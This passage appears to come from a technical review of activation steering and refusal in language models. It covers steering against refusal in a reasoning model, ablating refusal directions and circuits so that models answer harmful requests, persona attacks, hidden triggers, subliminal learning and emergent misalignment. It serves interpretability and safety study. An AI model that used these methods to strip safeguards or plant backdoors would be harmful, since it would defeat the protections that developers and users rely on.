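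Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning. The difference in means was among the best methods for detecting a concept but not for producing it, another sign that a direction can detect a property well without controlling it well. Features from sparse autoencoders did badly at both. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut the sparse autoencoder result. They got close to the benchmark's fine-tuning reference with a better procedure for selecting and labelling features, so some of the original failure came from choosing the wrong features.

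*AxBench* tests adding content, such as mentions of a bridge, that post-training does not discourage. Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours are more varied and include some that developers train against. The table gives average scores out of 100 for how strongly Llama 3.1 8B showed the behaviour.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
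| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth kind, formatting, gave mixed results. Steering could produce double spacing but often did worse than the prompt on capital letters.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can adjust a disposition but can't supply knowledge. This is plausible for a vector computed as a difference in means, because the facts needed to answer as Marie Curie change with each question, and averaging over many replies tends to cancel them and leave a general style. A prompt with her name lets the model retrieve whichever facts the question requires. But the limit may apply only to this kind of vector, since Kuratov and colleagues showed that an optimised vector can carry hundreds of words of specific text.

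Steering's lead on the first two kinds is doubtful. Across all the behaviours, steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted ones, and 44.0 for relevance, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. The personality replies may have been better than this average, but a lead of 2.9 points means little unless the replies are equally coherent. The test may also have understated what steering can do, because Bas and Novak steered at only one layer, which may not have suited every behaviour. They also used only one model and one judge.

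For misaligned behaviours, a one-line role prompt did almost as well as steering, which is surprising if one expects post-training to block prompts. Lu and colleagues saw a similar result with roles in the system prompt.

### Models that recover in mid-answer

An edit can also work at the start of a reply and fail by the end. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards an unrelated topic. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a much better explanation, even though the steering continued throughout.

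McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. They measured it as

resistance rate = share of replies that restart × share of restarts that improve the answer

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of steered replies and improved in about half of those, or 3.8% of the total. The four smaller models were all below 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 replies. These counts include only explicit restarts. McKenzie and colleagues also tried a judge that looked for gradual recovery, but on the replies it rated highest, its scores averaged 8.2 and human scores averaged 3.3, so they didn't use it for their figures.

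Comparing activations on questions paired with their own answers and with answers to other questions identified 26 features as candidates for involvement in recovery. Setting all 26 to zero cut restarts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and successful recoveries by 27%, from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off random features with similar activity didn't reduce recovery, and the effect of the 26 also appeared on new questions. Most of the recovery remained without these features, so they are only part of the cause.

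Visible off-topic text can trigger a restart by itself, so restarting doesn't require the model to detect interference with its activations. In a further control, McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic reply. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did in a matched comparison.

It is harder to explain why the steered model stays on topic after correcting itself. The model scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after its own correction. On-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from internal processes it triggers.

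A prompt can strengthen a model's resistance to an edit of its activations. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track whenever the answer went off-topic raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 14.8%. Experimenters should therefore keep the prompt constant when they test an edit. They should also score the whole reply, because a judge that reads only the opening would miss a later recovery.

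### Written reasoning and refusal

A reasoning model's answer depends on its written chain of thought as well as on the edited activations. Yang and colleagues separated these two influences in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They steered the model's activations against refusal and varied how they treated the chain of thought.

| Steering | Reasoning | Requests answered |
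|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| No | Copied from the steered run | 48% |

A second direction, computed at the end of the reasoning, gave 43% with the original reasoning. So the original text, which the model wrote leading up to a refusal, limited the effect of steering. This limit almost disappeared when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. About half of the effect remained after steering stopped, when the new reasoning could influence the model only as text.

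The 70% is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the unsteered model complies without any reasoning, and removing the reasoning may itself weaken refusal in a model trained to reason first. They also tested only one model and compared layers on the same requests used for the reported results, so the best figures may be slightly too high. But these problems don't affect the main lesson for testing, which is that an edit applied only to the final answer can look much weaker than one applied from the start of the reasoning.

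### One vector, four tasks

Even if an edit passes every control, works on new questions and leaves the model coherent, its vector may not be the model's representation of the behaviour. People who think it is usually rely on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which models represent concepts as directions. Under this hypothesis, more of a concept means a larger component along its direction, and combining concepts means adding their vectors.

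Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives counterexamples to both parts. Hewitt trained one vector v and four strengths so that

h + α₁v, h + α₂v, h + α₃v and h + α₄v

each steered a model towards a different task. One of the tasks was writing with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third one.

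If someone had tested the first vector only at α₁, it would have looked like a direction for the first task, and a random vector of the same length would presumably have failed. The controls would have shown that the direction matters at that strength, but not that it stands for the task in general, because at α₂ it produces something else. This is another reason to test a range of strengths and look at what the model does at each one, instead of scoring only the intended behaviour.

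One objection is that Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave oddly, while a difference in means comes from the model's own activations. Hewitt replies that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd too, and that optimised vectors often steer better. Mishra and colleagues' proof that almost no prompt reproduces a steered state partly supports this reply, since it also covers ordinary difference-in-means vectors. Still, the experiments show only that vectors can behave oddly, and don't measure how often vectors found in the usual way do so. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts. For refusal, Arditi and colleagues tested both adding and ablating the direction, which is better evidence than a single successful edit but doesn't establish what the direction represents.

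### A readable truth direction that answers barely depend on

The reverse mistake is to assume that a model uses any information a probe can read from its activations. *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) tested this assumption on models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. When told to answer as a European scholar in 1500, the models affirmed between 41% and 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. The outputs of probes trained to detect whether a model treats a statement as true shifted towards "true" on these falsehoods.

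The role seems to change what the model represents as true, but most of its effect on the answer must come about in some other way. When Ghosh removed the truth directions, the effect shrank by only 0% to 13%. A probe at the position where the model produces its answer had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with that answer, yet it accounted for just 1% to 18% of the role's effect.

Ghosh is confident about the effect of the role but less sure of the mechanism, and used only linear probes. The model may also hold the same information in several places. If so, removing one copy that a probe can read would change little, even if the model normally uses that copy. An ablation that has little effect therefore shows only that the answer doesn't depend on that direction alone, not that the model ignores truth when it plays a role.

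## How post-training turns weight changes into shifts in activations

Post-training stores a behaviour in a model's weights, which affect the output through the model's activations. An activation edit blocks the behaviour without changing the weights, so the behaviour returns when the edit stops.

Suppose post-training changed 30 layers, and each now adds a little to the residual stream along the same direction whenever a request looks harmful. Ablating that direction would stop the model from refusing, even though all 30 changes would still be in place. The edit would work just as well if post-training had changed only one layer. A successful edit therefore shows that the behaviour depends on a single direction, but not which weights store it.

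### From new weights to new activations

Many steps inside a transformer multiply an activation h by a matrix of weights W and add a fixed vector b, the bias. If training changes W by ΔW and b by Δb, the result of the step changes by

Δh = ΔW·h + Δb

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this formula with adjustable strengths to describe both fine-tuning and steering. Ordinary steering is equivalent to changing the bias, which adds the same vector whatever h is, whereas a change in W adds a vector that depends on h. For example, suppose ΔW adds the second coordinate of h to the first. If h is (3, 4), the shift is (4, 0), but if h is (3, 0), there is no shift. Steering with (4, 0) would match the weight change in the first case but not in the second.

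This difference may help explain why prompts fail. A prompt changes h, so it can change the first term of the formula but not the second. If post-training only added a constant shift, no prompt could prevent it, and a prompt could only counteract it through other parts of the computation, but an experimenter could subtract it from the activations. How much this explains depends on how close to constant the shifts from real training are.

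Xu and colleagues also scaled weight changes up and down, as one would a steering vector, in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. Weight changes and steering vectors gave similar curves, with the log odds of the intended behaviour rising roughly linearly at first and then levelling off. In both cases, the model's ability to write a sensible answer was best near zero strength and declined on either side. Xu and colleagues attribute this decline to activations leaving their normal range.

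### Where the equivalence fails

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out how closely an edit can imitate fine-tuning inside an MLP. In most current models, the MLP computes

MLP(h) = W_d·m, where m = φ(W_g·h) ⊙ (W_u·h)

Here φ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Fine-tuning can change all three matrices. If the changes are small, the output changes by approximately

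(ΔW_d)·m + W_d·(the change in m caused by ΔW_g and ΔW_u)

Steering the activation before it enters the MLP changes the output by approximately

W_d·(the change in m caused by Δh)

The second expression has no term matching (ΔW_d)·m, the effect of new output weights. Steering after the MLP can supply that term. But the MLP's output accounts for only 40% to 70% of the size of the full layer's output, so Adila and colleagues recommend editing the residual stream at the end of the layer, where an edit can also imitate changes to attention.

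At that point, some shift always reproduces fine-tuning exactly:

δh = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

Adila and colleagues call this the oracle. It can take a different value at every token of every text, so it is no simpler than the fine-tuned model. The question is whether something simpler can replace it.

Small adapters that add a vector computed from the current activation at every layer came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on four models, averaged over six benchmarks, mostly of reasoning. They had at most 0.04% as many trained parameters. With one fixed vector per layer, which is closer to ordinary steering, the average shortfall was 1.7 to 4.7 points. The gap was much larger on some tasks. On ListOps, a test of computing the result of nested operations on lists of digits, Qwen 3 4B scored 65.3% with fixed vectors and 77.1% with full fine-tuning. The adapters and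 vectors were trained directly on these tasks, so the results show that activation shifts can do much of what fine-tuning does, but not that fine-tuning works through the same shifts.

Adila and colleagues also prove that the two methods can express different functions. A layer's output is the sum of the incoming residual stream x and what the layer adds to it, F(x). Fine-tuning the MLP's output weights changes F(x) and leaves x alone, while an edit at the end of the layer acts on the sum. In a one-dimensional example, let F(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise:

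| Output | x = 2 | x = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original: x + F(x) | 4 | −2 |
| Fine-tuned: x + 2F(x) | 6 | −2 |
| Edit that rescales: 1.5(x + F(x)) | 6 | −3 |
| Edit that adds a constant: x + F(x) + 2 | 6 | 0 |

Both edits match fine-tuning on the first input but not on the second. In a real model, x and F(x) may lie along different directions, which would let an edit treat them separately. The first comparison, between small changes, is also approximate and may not hold when training changes the weights a lot.

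### Training that amounts to one added vector

Many fine-tuning experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes W and trains a restricted correction to it. In the simplest case, with rank 1, the correction consists of two vectors, a and u, and

ΔW·h = (a·h)u

The correction always pushes along u, and the input sets only its strength and sign. This is already a kind of steering. A LoRA of rank 64 can push along up to 64 directions.

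Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, used rank 64 on Gemma 3 12B and found that nearly all the pushes lay along one line. They were studying models that draw conclusions from facts scattered across their training data. In one task, a model learns the distances between "City 12345" and various real cities, and can then say that City 12345 is Tokyo. In another, a model learns to choose the risky option every time and then describes itself as risk-seeking.

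Researchers trained a LoRA in a single layer and compared the vectors it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. On three of the four tasks, almost every pair of vectors had a cosine similarity near 1 or −1. Steering vectors trained directly, without a LoRA, performed as well or better on these tasks.

In a task about identifying functions, however, different training runs produced vectors with low similarity to one another. None closely resembled the obvious candidate, the activation for the function's real name minus the activation for its code name. The clean result also came from training restricted to one layer. Training LoRAs in all layers, which is closer to ordinary practice, mostly failed to produce the surprising conclusions about cities and functions.

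On the fourth task, the model had to choose riskily when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safely otherwise. Surprisingly, a vector added to the last token every time, with or without the trigger, was enough for nearly perfect choices on new examples of the same kind. Attention may explain this. If v is the added vector, W_Q the matrix that forms the attention query and k the key of an earlier token, then the attention score before scaling is

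(W_Q·(h + v))·k = (W_Q·h)·k + (W_Q·v)·k

The extra term is large only if the prompt contains a token whose key matches W_Q·v. When Wang and colleagues restored the original queries at the last token, the trigger stopped working, which supports this explanation. Neither this model nor the version trained with LoRA learned to report that it had a trigger. By the same mechanism, a constant shift could in principle make a model refuse only harmful requests.

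*Subliminal learning* shows a vector passing from one model to another through training data. Cloud and colleagues discovered that if a prompt makes a model love cats and the model then writes sequences of numbers, a copy fine-tuned on those numbers also comes to prefer cats. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, compared two vectors:

v(teacher) = mean(h with the cat prompt) − mean(h with a neutral prompt)

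v(student) = mean(h after fine-tuning) − mean(h before fine-tuning)

The teacher's and student's vectors grew steadily more alike during training. Steering the original model with the student's vector made it prefer cats. Resetting the component of the student's activations along that vector to its original value removed more than half of the preference. Ablating the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Training had turned the prompt's effect on the teacher's activations into a change in the student's weights, which produced a similar shift in the student's activations without the prompt.

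Steering also predicted which preferences would transfer. Across 16 animals, how well steering produced a preference correlated at 0.752 with how well the student acquired it, and preferences for the four animals where steering had no effect didn't transfer. But preferences transferred only with low-rank training and an adaptive optimiser, which scales the update to each weight separately. With full fine-tuning, students picked up the vector more weakly and less consistently, so Blank and colleagues don't claim that one vector explains everything.

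Similarly, when training on insecure code makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, adding the average shift in its activations to those of the original model can reproduce the misbehaviour. Cao, Lou and colleagues showed this in Qwen3.5 27B in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). The steered model gave coherent harmful answers more often than the fine-tuned one, but they had tripled the shift, so the result is weak evidence about which method is more dangerous at equal strength.

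For reinforcement learning, the evidence comes mainly from capabilities rather than dispositions. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained only steering vectors and matched the mathematics scores of models in which reinforcement learning could change every weight. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that steering vectors also recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning in image and video models. A LoRA with the same number of trained values did no detectably better there, but it recovered more of the effect of supervised fine-tuning that taught an image model a particular subject. A single vector may therefore suit some kinds of training more than others.

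Most of these experiments trained a model on something narrow. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that such training leaves a bias in the activations that researchers can detect even on top of the larger difference between a base model and a chat model. This suggests that narrow training leaves a disproportionately strong trace of its objective. Ordinary post-training has many objectives, so its overall effect is probably less like adding one vector, though its effect on a single behaviour might still be like that.

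### A vector in place of moral training

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, tested whether a vector could replace training meant to make a model resist persona attacks. Singh trained Gemma 2 27B, already a chat model, on a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. The reward combined the game's payoff with another model's rating of Gemma's moral reasoning. In a quarter of the games, a prompt gave Gemma an immoral persona.

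Singh then had the models choose among four actions in each of 205 moral scenarios. Each choice had a score from 0 to 1, with lower scores for more ethical choices. Five persona attacks raised the original model's score by an average of 0.175 but the trained model's by only 0.030. With training on the same personas but a random reward, the score still rose by 0.168, so exposure to the attacks was not enough to make the model resist them.

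The vector was the trained model's average activation on attacked prompts minus the original model's, at layer 21 of 46. Adding it to the original model at every token cut the average rise from 0.173 (measured in a separate run) to 0.054. As a share of what training achieved, this is

(0.173 − 0.054) / (0.173 − 0.030) ≈ 83%

The "Fiction" attack, which casts the model as the schemer Lord Varys from *Game of Thrones*, remained the most effective. Singh reports that the vector recovered only 29% on this attack, but that figure is the fall in the raw score, from 0.280 to 0.198, and training only lowered the score to 0.167. Relative to each model's score without an attack, Fiction raised the score by 0.220 in the original model, 0.139 with the vector and 0.122 with training, so the vector again achieved about 83% of training's reduction. The vector left Fiction largely unsolved because training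 had too, not because this attack was especially hard to capture with a vector.

A safety instruction in the system prompt did much less. In a smaller test with 30 scenarios, it lowered the original model's Fiction score only from 0.265 to 0.252. Against an attack claiming that the model's ethical reasoning had been switched off, it worsened the score from 0.201 to 0.270. However, Singh tried only one instruction, compared with ten nonzero strengths for the vector.

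At half the final strength, the vector had little or no benefit at the other layers Singh tried. But Singh chose the layer and strength partly from the results on these scenarios, and reports no control using a random vector of the same length. The average rise is also unreliable on its own, since it reached zero at eight times the chosen strength because the model no longer gave readable answers.

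Training seems to have changed the model's computation in many places, yet one vector at one layer reproduced most of training's average effect on the model's ethical choices. The trained model's activations differed most from the original's in the earliest layers, but the vector worked at layer 21. Singh also switched off 160 attention heads in five layers of the trained model, one at a time, and found heads that supported ethical choices from layer 12 to layer 36. This test used only 30 scenarios, so some of the smaller effects may be noise.

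### Why refusal takes up so few directions

Requests can be harmful in many ways, yet ablating one direction in the model's activations is often enough to stop most refusals. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) proposes that this happens partly because refusals often begin with the same words. Labunets tested the idea on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers.

During supervised refusal training, the model sees a harmful request and learns to predict a refusal. Let r be the refusal's first token, h the final activation just before it, w_k the output vector for token k, and p_k the probability the model currently gives that token. The loss on the first token is −log p_r. If one could change h directly, the quickest way to lower this loss would be to move it along

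w_r − Σ p_k·w_k

This moves h towards w_r, the output vector of the desired first token, and away from the average output vector of the tokens the model already expects. If every refusal begins with "I", w_r is the same in every example, so the shifts in h share a large component even when the requests have nothing else in common. The shifts aren't identical, because the average varies with the request.

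Preference training may create a similar pressure. The difference in log probability between two possible next tokens is h·(w₊ − w₋), where h is the final activation and w₊ and w₋ are the output vectors for the preferred token and the other one. *MetaSteer* (2026) therefore describes direct preference optimisation as adding roughly one direction to the final activation. For whole replies, the formula is exact only at the first token where they differ. If the preferred replies usually begin one way and the rejected ones another, w₊ − w₋ will be much the same across requests.

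To measure how concentrated a set of vectors is, Labunets uses stable rank. If the vectors are the rows of a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, then

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A set of vectors has a stable rank of 1 if they all lie along one line, and 4 if they lie along four perpendicular lines with equal total strength along each.

For the first-token targets, the calculation is simple. Each refusal becomes a row with a 1 in the column for its first token and 0 everywhere else. The squared singular values are then just the counts of the tokens, so for N refusals

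stable rank = N / (largest count) = 1 / (largest first-token frequency)

If 80 refusals all begin with "I", the stable rank is 80/80 = 1. If four openings each occur 20 times, it is 80/20 = 4. A few rare openings raise it only slightly. If 60 refusals begin with "I" and the other 20 each begin differently, it is 80/60, or about 1.3.

This formula is exact for the targets but not for the activations. The model's current predictions and its output vectors also affect the gradients at the last layer. Those gradients pass back through earlier layers, which can concentrate them in fewer directions or spread them across more. If every example passed through the same invertible linear map, and the map stretched some directions at most κ times as much as others, the stable rank could change by a factor of at most κ². Real transformers apply a different map to each prompt. Labunets fitted one shared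 map from the gradients at layer 15 to those at layer 7, and it left about 35% of the layer 7 gradients' squared size unexplained, even on the examples used to fit it. Training also changes the weights rather than h itself, which further alters the resulting shift.

### Testing the account

Labunets therefore measured the shifts directly by taking one tiny training step on the first token of a reply to each of 60 prompts in a set, recording how the activations changed and restoring the weights each time. Across seven sets of prompts, steps towards refusals moved the activations at layer 7 along the refusal direction on average, while steps towards compliant replies or random English words moved them the opposite way. The shifts towards refusal had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, close to those of the refusal activations.

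The main axis of these shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, so the two partly matched. The steps also started from a finished model that already refused. In such a model, anything that makes refusal more likely might move the activations along the refusal direction, regardless of what created that direction.

OLMo's released checkpoints give some evidence about when refusal develops during post-training. The base model rarely refused, and ablating the refusal direction had almost no effect on it. After instruction fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of 60 harmful requests, and its refusal direction was already close to the final one. Ablation had a larger effect after the later stages of post-training, and the first-token account doesn't explain this increase. The stages differ in data, objective and length, so comparing them can't isolate the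 cause.

Labunets tested the role of refusal openings by pairing the same 80 harmful prompts with refusals that began in 1 to 16 different ways. More varied openings raised the stable rank of the gradients in layers 7 to 15. Labunets also compared groups of prompts whose refusals in the dataset had more or less varied openings. Ablation had a slightly smaller effect on refusal in the more varied groups, but the prompts also differed between groups, which could explain the result.

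The fine-tuning experiment avoided that problem. Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings equally often, and compared the copies when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the refusal activations had a higher stable rank and ablation removed fewer refusals. Over the whole of training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 0.55 (22 of the 40 questions) with 8 openings and 0.375 (15 questions) with 16. In both cases the effect peaked early and then declined, so further training also seems to have made refusal more robust to ablation.

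This is the best evidence that openings matter, because the experiment changed them deliberately. But the experiment was small, and the difference between 22 and 15 could be partly chance. Labunets also calculated each refusal direction from the same prompts used to test it, which favours the attacker. The derivation covers only the first token of supervised refusals, leaving out the rest of the reply and reinforcement learning. The experiments used one small model and English text.

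A shared direction could also have causes other than similar openings. Joad and colleagues broke refusal activations into smaller features and found a core common to different kinds of refusal, and others that shaped the style of each kind. Training on similar openings followed by different explanations could produce this pattern, but so could a general decision to decline, which the model then words in different ways. Labunets tested removing only a single direction, so varied openings may have spread refusal over a few directions that an attacker could still remove together.

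## Finding which parts of the model carry the behaviour

Attention steps and MLPs produce a direction in the activations, using weights learned in training. Researchers have several methods for tracing a behaviour back to these parts, and these methods support different conclusions.

The most direct way to look for these parts is to subtract the model's weights before post-training from its weights afterwards. This shows what changed, but not which changes matter for refusal, because post-training changes the weights for many purposes. The size of a change is also a poor guide, because a small change to a weight can have a large effect if the weight's input is large.

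Researchers can also compare the activations of a model with safety training and one without it on the same text. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) ranked individual neurons by how much their activations differed between two such models. The ranking only suggests candidates, so the researchers then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, to find how many of the neurons they had to patch to change the model's safety substantially.

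Patching tests whether a part is enough to change the output, while removing the part tests whether the model needs it, and the two tests can disagree. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation along the refusal direction reaches 2, and two MLPs each add 2 on harmful requests. Removing either MLP leaves 2, so the model still refuses, and removing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Yet copying either MLP's output from a harmful request into a run on a harmless one would make the model refuse. In real models, the remaining parts can also change their output in ways that compensate for a removal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports this "Hydra effect" in a Gemma model trained with ORPO, a form of preference training.

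### Components that write the refusal direction

Ablating a direction in the residual stream removes what many components have written along it. An edit at the input of layer l, the usual kind, comes after 2l + 1 components, counting the step that turns tokens into vectors. To find which of them matter, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, removed the refusal direction from the outputs of chosen attention steps and MLPs before those outputs were added to the stream.

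Even 27 components have 134 million possible subsets, too many to try. So Siu and colleagues started with all the components and repeatedly dropped the least useful one. They first judged usefulness by the effect on the refusal component, then by how often the model gave harmful answers. They also tested the dropped components on their own.

| Model | Components kept | Share of the full edit's effect | Attack success from editing only the rest |
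|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 11 of 39 | 90.9% | 34.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 of 29 | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 10 of 35 | 100.5% | 17.8% |

The last column shows that editing the other components did almost nothing in Gemma and Phi, so the selected set accounts for the edit's effect there. In Qwen and Mistral, other components also carried some of the signal. The selection was fairly stable, since a core of 8 to 12 components remained when the search broke ties at random.

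Still, the selected sets contain 28% to 48% of the components, spread over many layers. MLPs outnumber attention steps in all four sets, although the attention steps contributed most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Some MLPs pushed against refusal. The method finds where the model assembles the direction, which may not be where post-training changed the weights. A component could write more of the direction after training because its own weights changed or because its input from an earlier component changed.

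Siu and colleagues also report that refusal is concentrated in about half of the residual stream's coordinates. The largest 51% to 54% of the refusal vector's coordinates made up 95% of its squared length. When they measured the refusal component using only these coordinates, editing the selected components still had 86% to 99% of the full edit's effect. They take this as a sign that some coordinates have a special role, which would qualify Elhage and colleagues' point that the architecture favours none.

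I don't think the numbers support this.

A random vector would give nearly the same result, because if a vector's coordinates follow a normal distribution, the largest 55% of them make up 95% of its squared length. The shortened vector also has a cosine similarity of √0.95, or about 0.97, with the full one, so it should work almost as well. As a control, Siu and colleagues randomly rotated the refusal direction without changing the activations, and found that the edit stopped working. But a randomly rotated direction is a random direction, and ablating a random direction does little even with every coordinate included.

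### Neurons reused from pretraining

Components can be divided further into neurons. In the MLP formula W_d·m, each entry of m is one neuron's activation, which multiplies one column of W_d. A neuron therefore always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, and the context sets only the strength and sign. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

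Many researchers had given up on neurons because a single one often responds to unrelated texts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron adds. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about who wrote the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a description of a model's computation in terms of neurons is as sparse as one in terms of sparse autoencoder features.

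In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the base versions. The fine-tuned models had learned hidden triggers, broad misbehaviour from narrow training, or preferences passed on through unrelated data. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had from pretraining. If a neuron already adds a useful vector, training would only have to change when it becomes active. But these models were trained on narrow behaviours for research, and the ordinary post-training of a chat model may change more about the neurons than when they become active.

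### Refusal circuits before safety training

If post-training reuses existing parts of a model, base models should already contain some of the parts that produce refusals. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B for a refusal circuit, a small set of MLP neurons that can produce refusals by itself. The base versions of these models refused between 16% and 48% of harmful requests in one dataset.

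Their search leaves the weights alone and learns a mask that assigns each neuron either to the circuit or to the rest of the model. It minimises

α × (loss on refusals, using only the circuit) + β × (loss on harmful answers, using only the rest) + λ × (size of the circuit)

where α, β and λ set the importance of each term. The attention steps stay in place throughout. The resulting circuits contained less than 1% of the MLP neurons. On harmful requests from a different dataset, the circuits alone refused every time and the rest of the model never did.

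A circuit that refused everything would also score 100%, so this result doesn't show that the circuit detects harm. The search may even have created the refusal through its choice of neurons, since choosing among so many is itself a powerful form of training. Removing the circuits from the full models gives better evidence. The rate of harmful answers on HarmBench rose from 48% to 91% in Llama, from 33% to 89% in Qwen and from 42% to 88% in Mistral, while removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

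Nor is there just one such circuit. Yu and colleagues repeated the search on the same model and compared the results by Jaccard similarity:

J = neurons in both circuits / neurons in at least one

The average was 0.26, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 41% of their neurons, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

They also followed the circuit through the early stages of safety training in Llama, starting each search from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint. The similarity between circuits at neighbouring checkpoints fell gradually from 0.98 to 0.78, and the later circuits had a similarity of about 0.60 to the base model's circuit. The circuits' membership kept changing even though this search method was bound to make them look fairly continuous.

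Labunets found that ablating the refusal direction did almost nothing in the base version of OLMo-2 1B. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding above, because that model rarely refused, so there was little to remove. Labunets also tested a direction rather than neurons, and a base model could contain neurons that produce refusals without yet having a single direction that controls them.

### Confining training to the circuit

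Yu and colleagues then limited safety training to the neurons in the circuit. They compared this with ordinary LoRA training and with training an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. For Mistral, they used a version already trained to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests that got harmful answers after supervised fine-tuning on refusals (SFT) or direct preference optimisation (DPO).

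| Model and training | Before | Ordinary LoRA | Random neurons | Refusal circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 50.3 | 17.0 | 18.9 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 50.3 | 17.0 | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 34.0 | 0.6 | 20.8 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, DPO | 34.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 39.6 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 39.6 | 16.4 | 37.7 | 7.6 |

The circuit did better than random neurons in five of six cases and tied in the other. Its average lead over four repeated runs per model was between 7 and 15 percentage points. So the search found neurons that are unusually good for teaching refusal. The circuit did better than ordinary LoRA in three cases, worse in two and tied in one.

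Training only the circuit did less damage to the models' other behaviour than ordinary LoRA. No score on the three tests of general ability fell by more than 1.5 points, and the models refused fewer harmless requests than the LoRA-trained ones in four of six cases. For Llama with SFT, over-refusal was 1.6% after circuit training and 18.8% after LoRA. Yu and colleagues suggest that ordinary safety training harms other abilities because it also changes weights that serve them. However, training random neurons gave 2.8% over-refusal, so most of the reduction came from changing few weights, wherever they were. Some of it also came from refusing less in general. On XSTest requests that should be refused, the circuit-trained models gave harmful answers more often than the LoRA-trained ones in four of six cases. For Qwen with DPO, the rates were 36% after circuit training and 1% after LoRA.

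In Llama, training a randomly chosen set of fewer than 1% of the MLP neurons cut harmful answers from 50% to 19% with one method and to 7% with the other. Refusal can evidently be taught through many different parts of a model.

### The first words of an answer

In 2024, Qi and colleagues argued that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. They compared the next-token probabilities of safety-trained models and their base versions throughout harmful answers, and found the largest differences near the beginning. Base models also became much more likely to refuse when the researchers started the answer for them with the opening words of a refusal.

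This is because a base model's training data contains many refusals, so the model can already continue one once it has started. Suppose it starts a refusal 1% of the time and completes 90% of those it starts, giving an overall refusal rate of 0.9%. If training raises the first figure to 99% and leaves the second alone, the overall rate rises to about 89%, even though nothing after the opening has changed.

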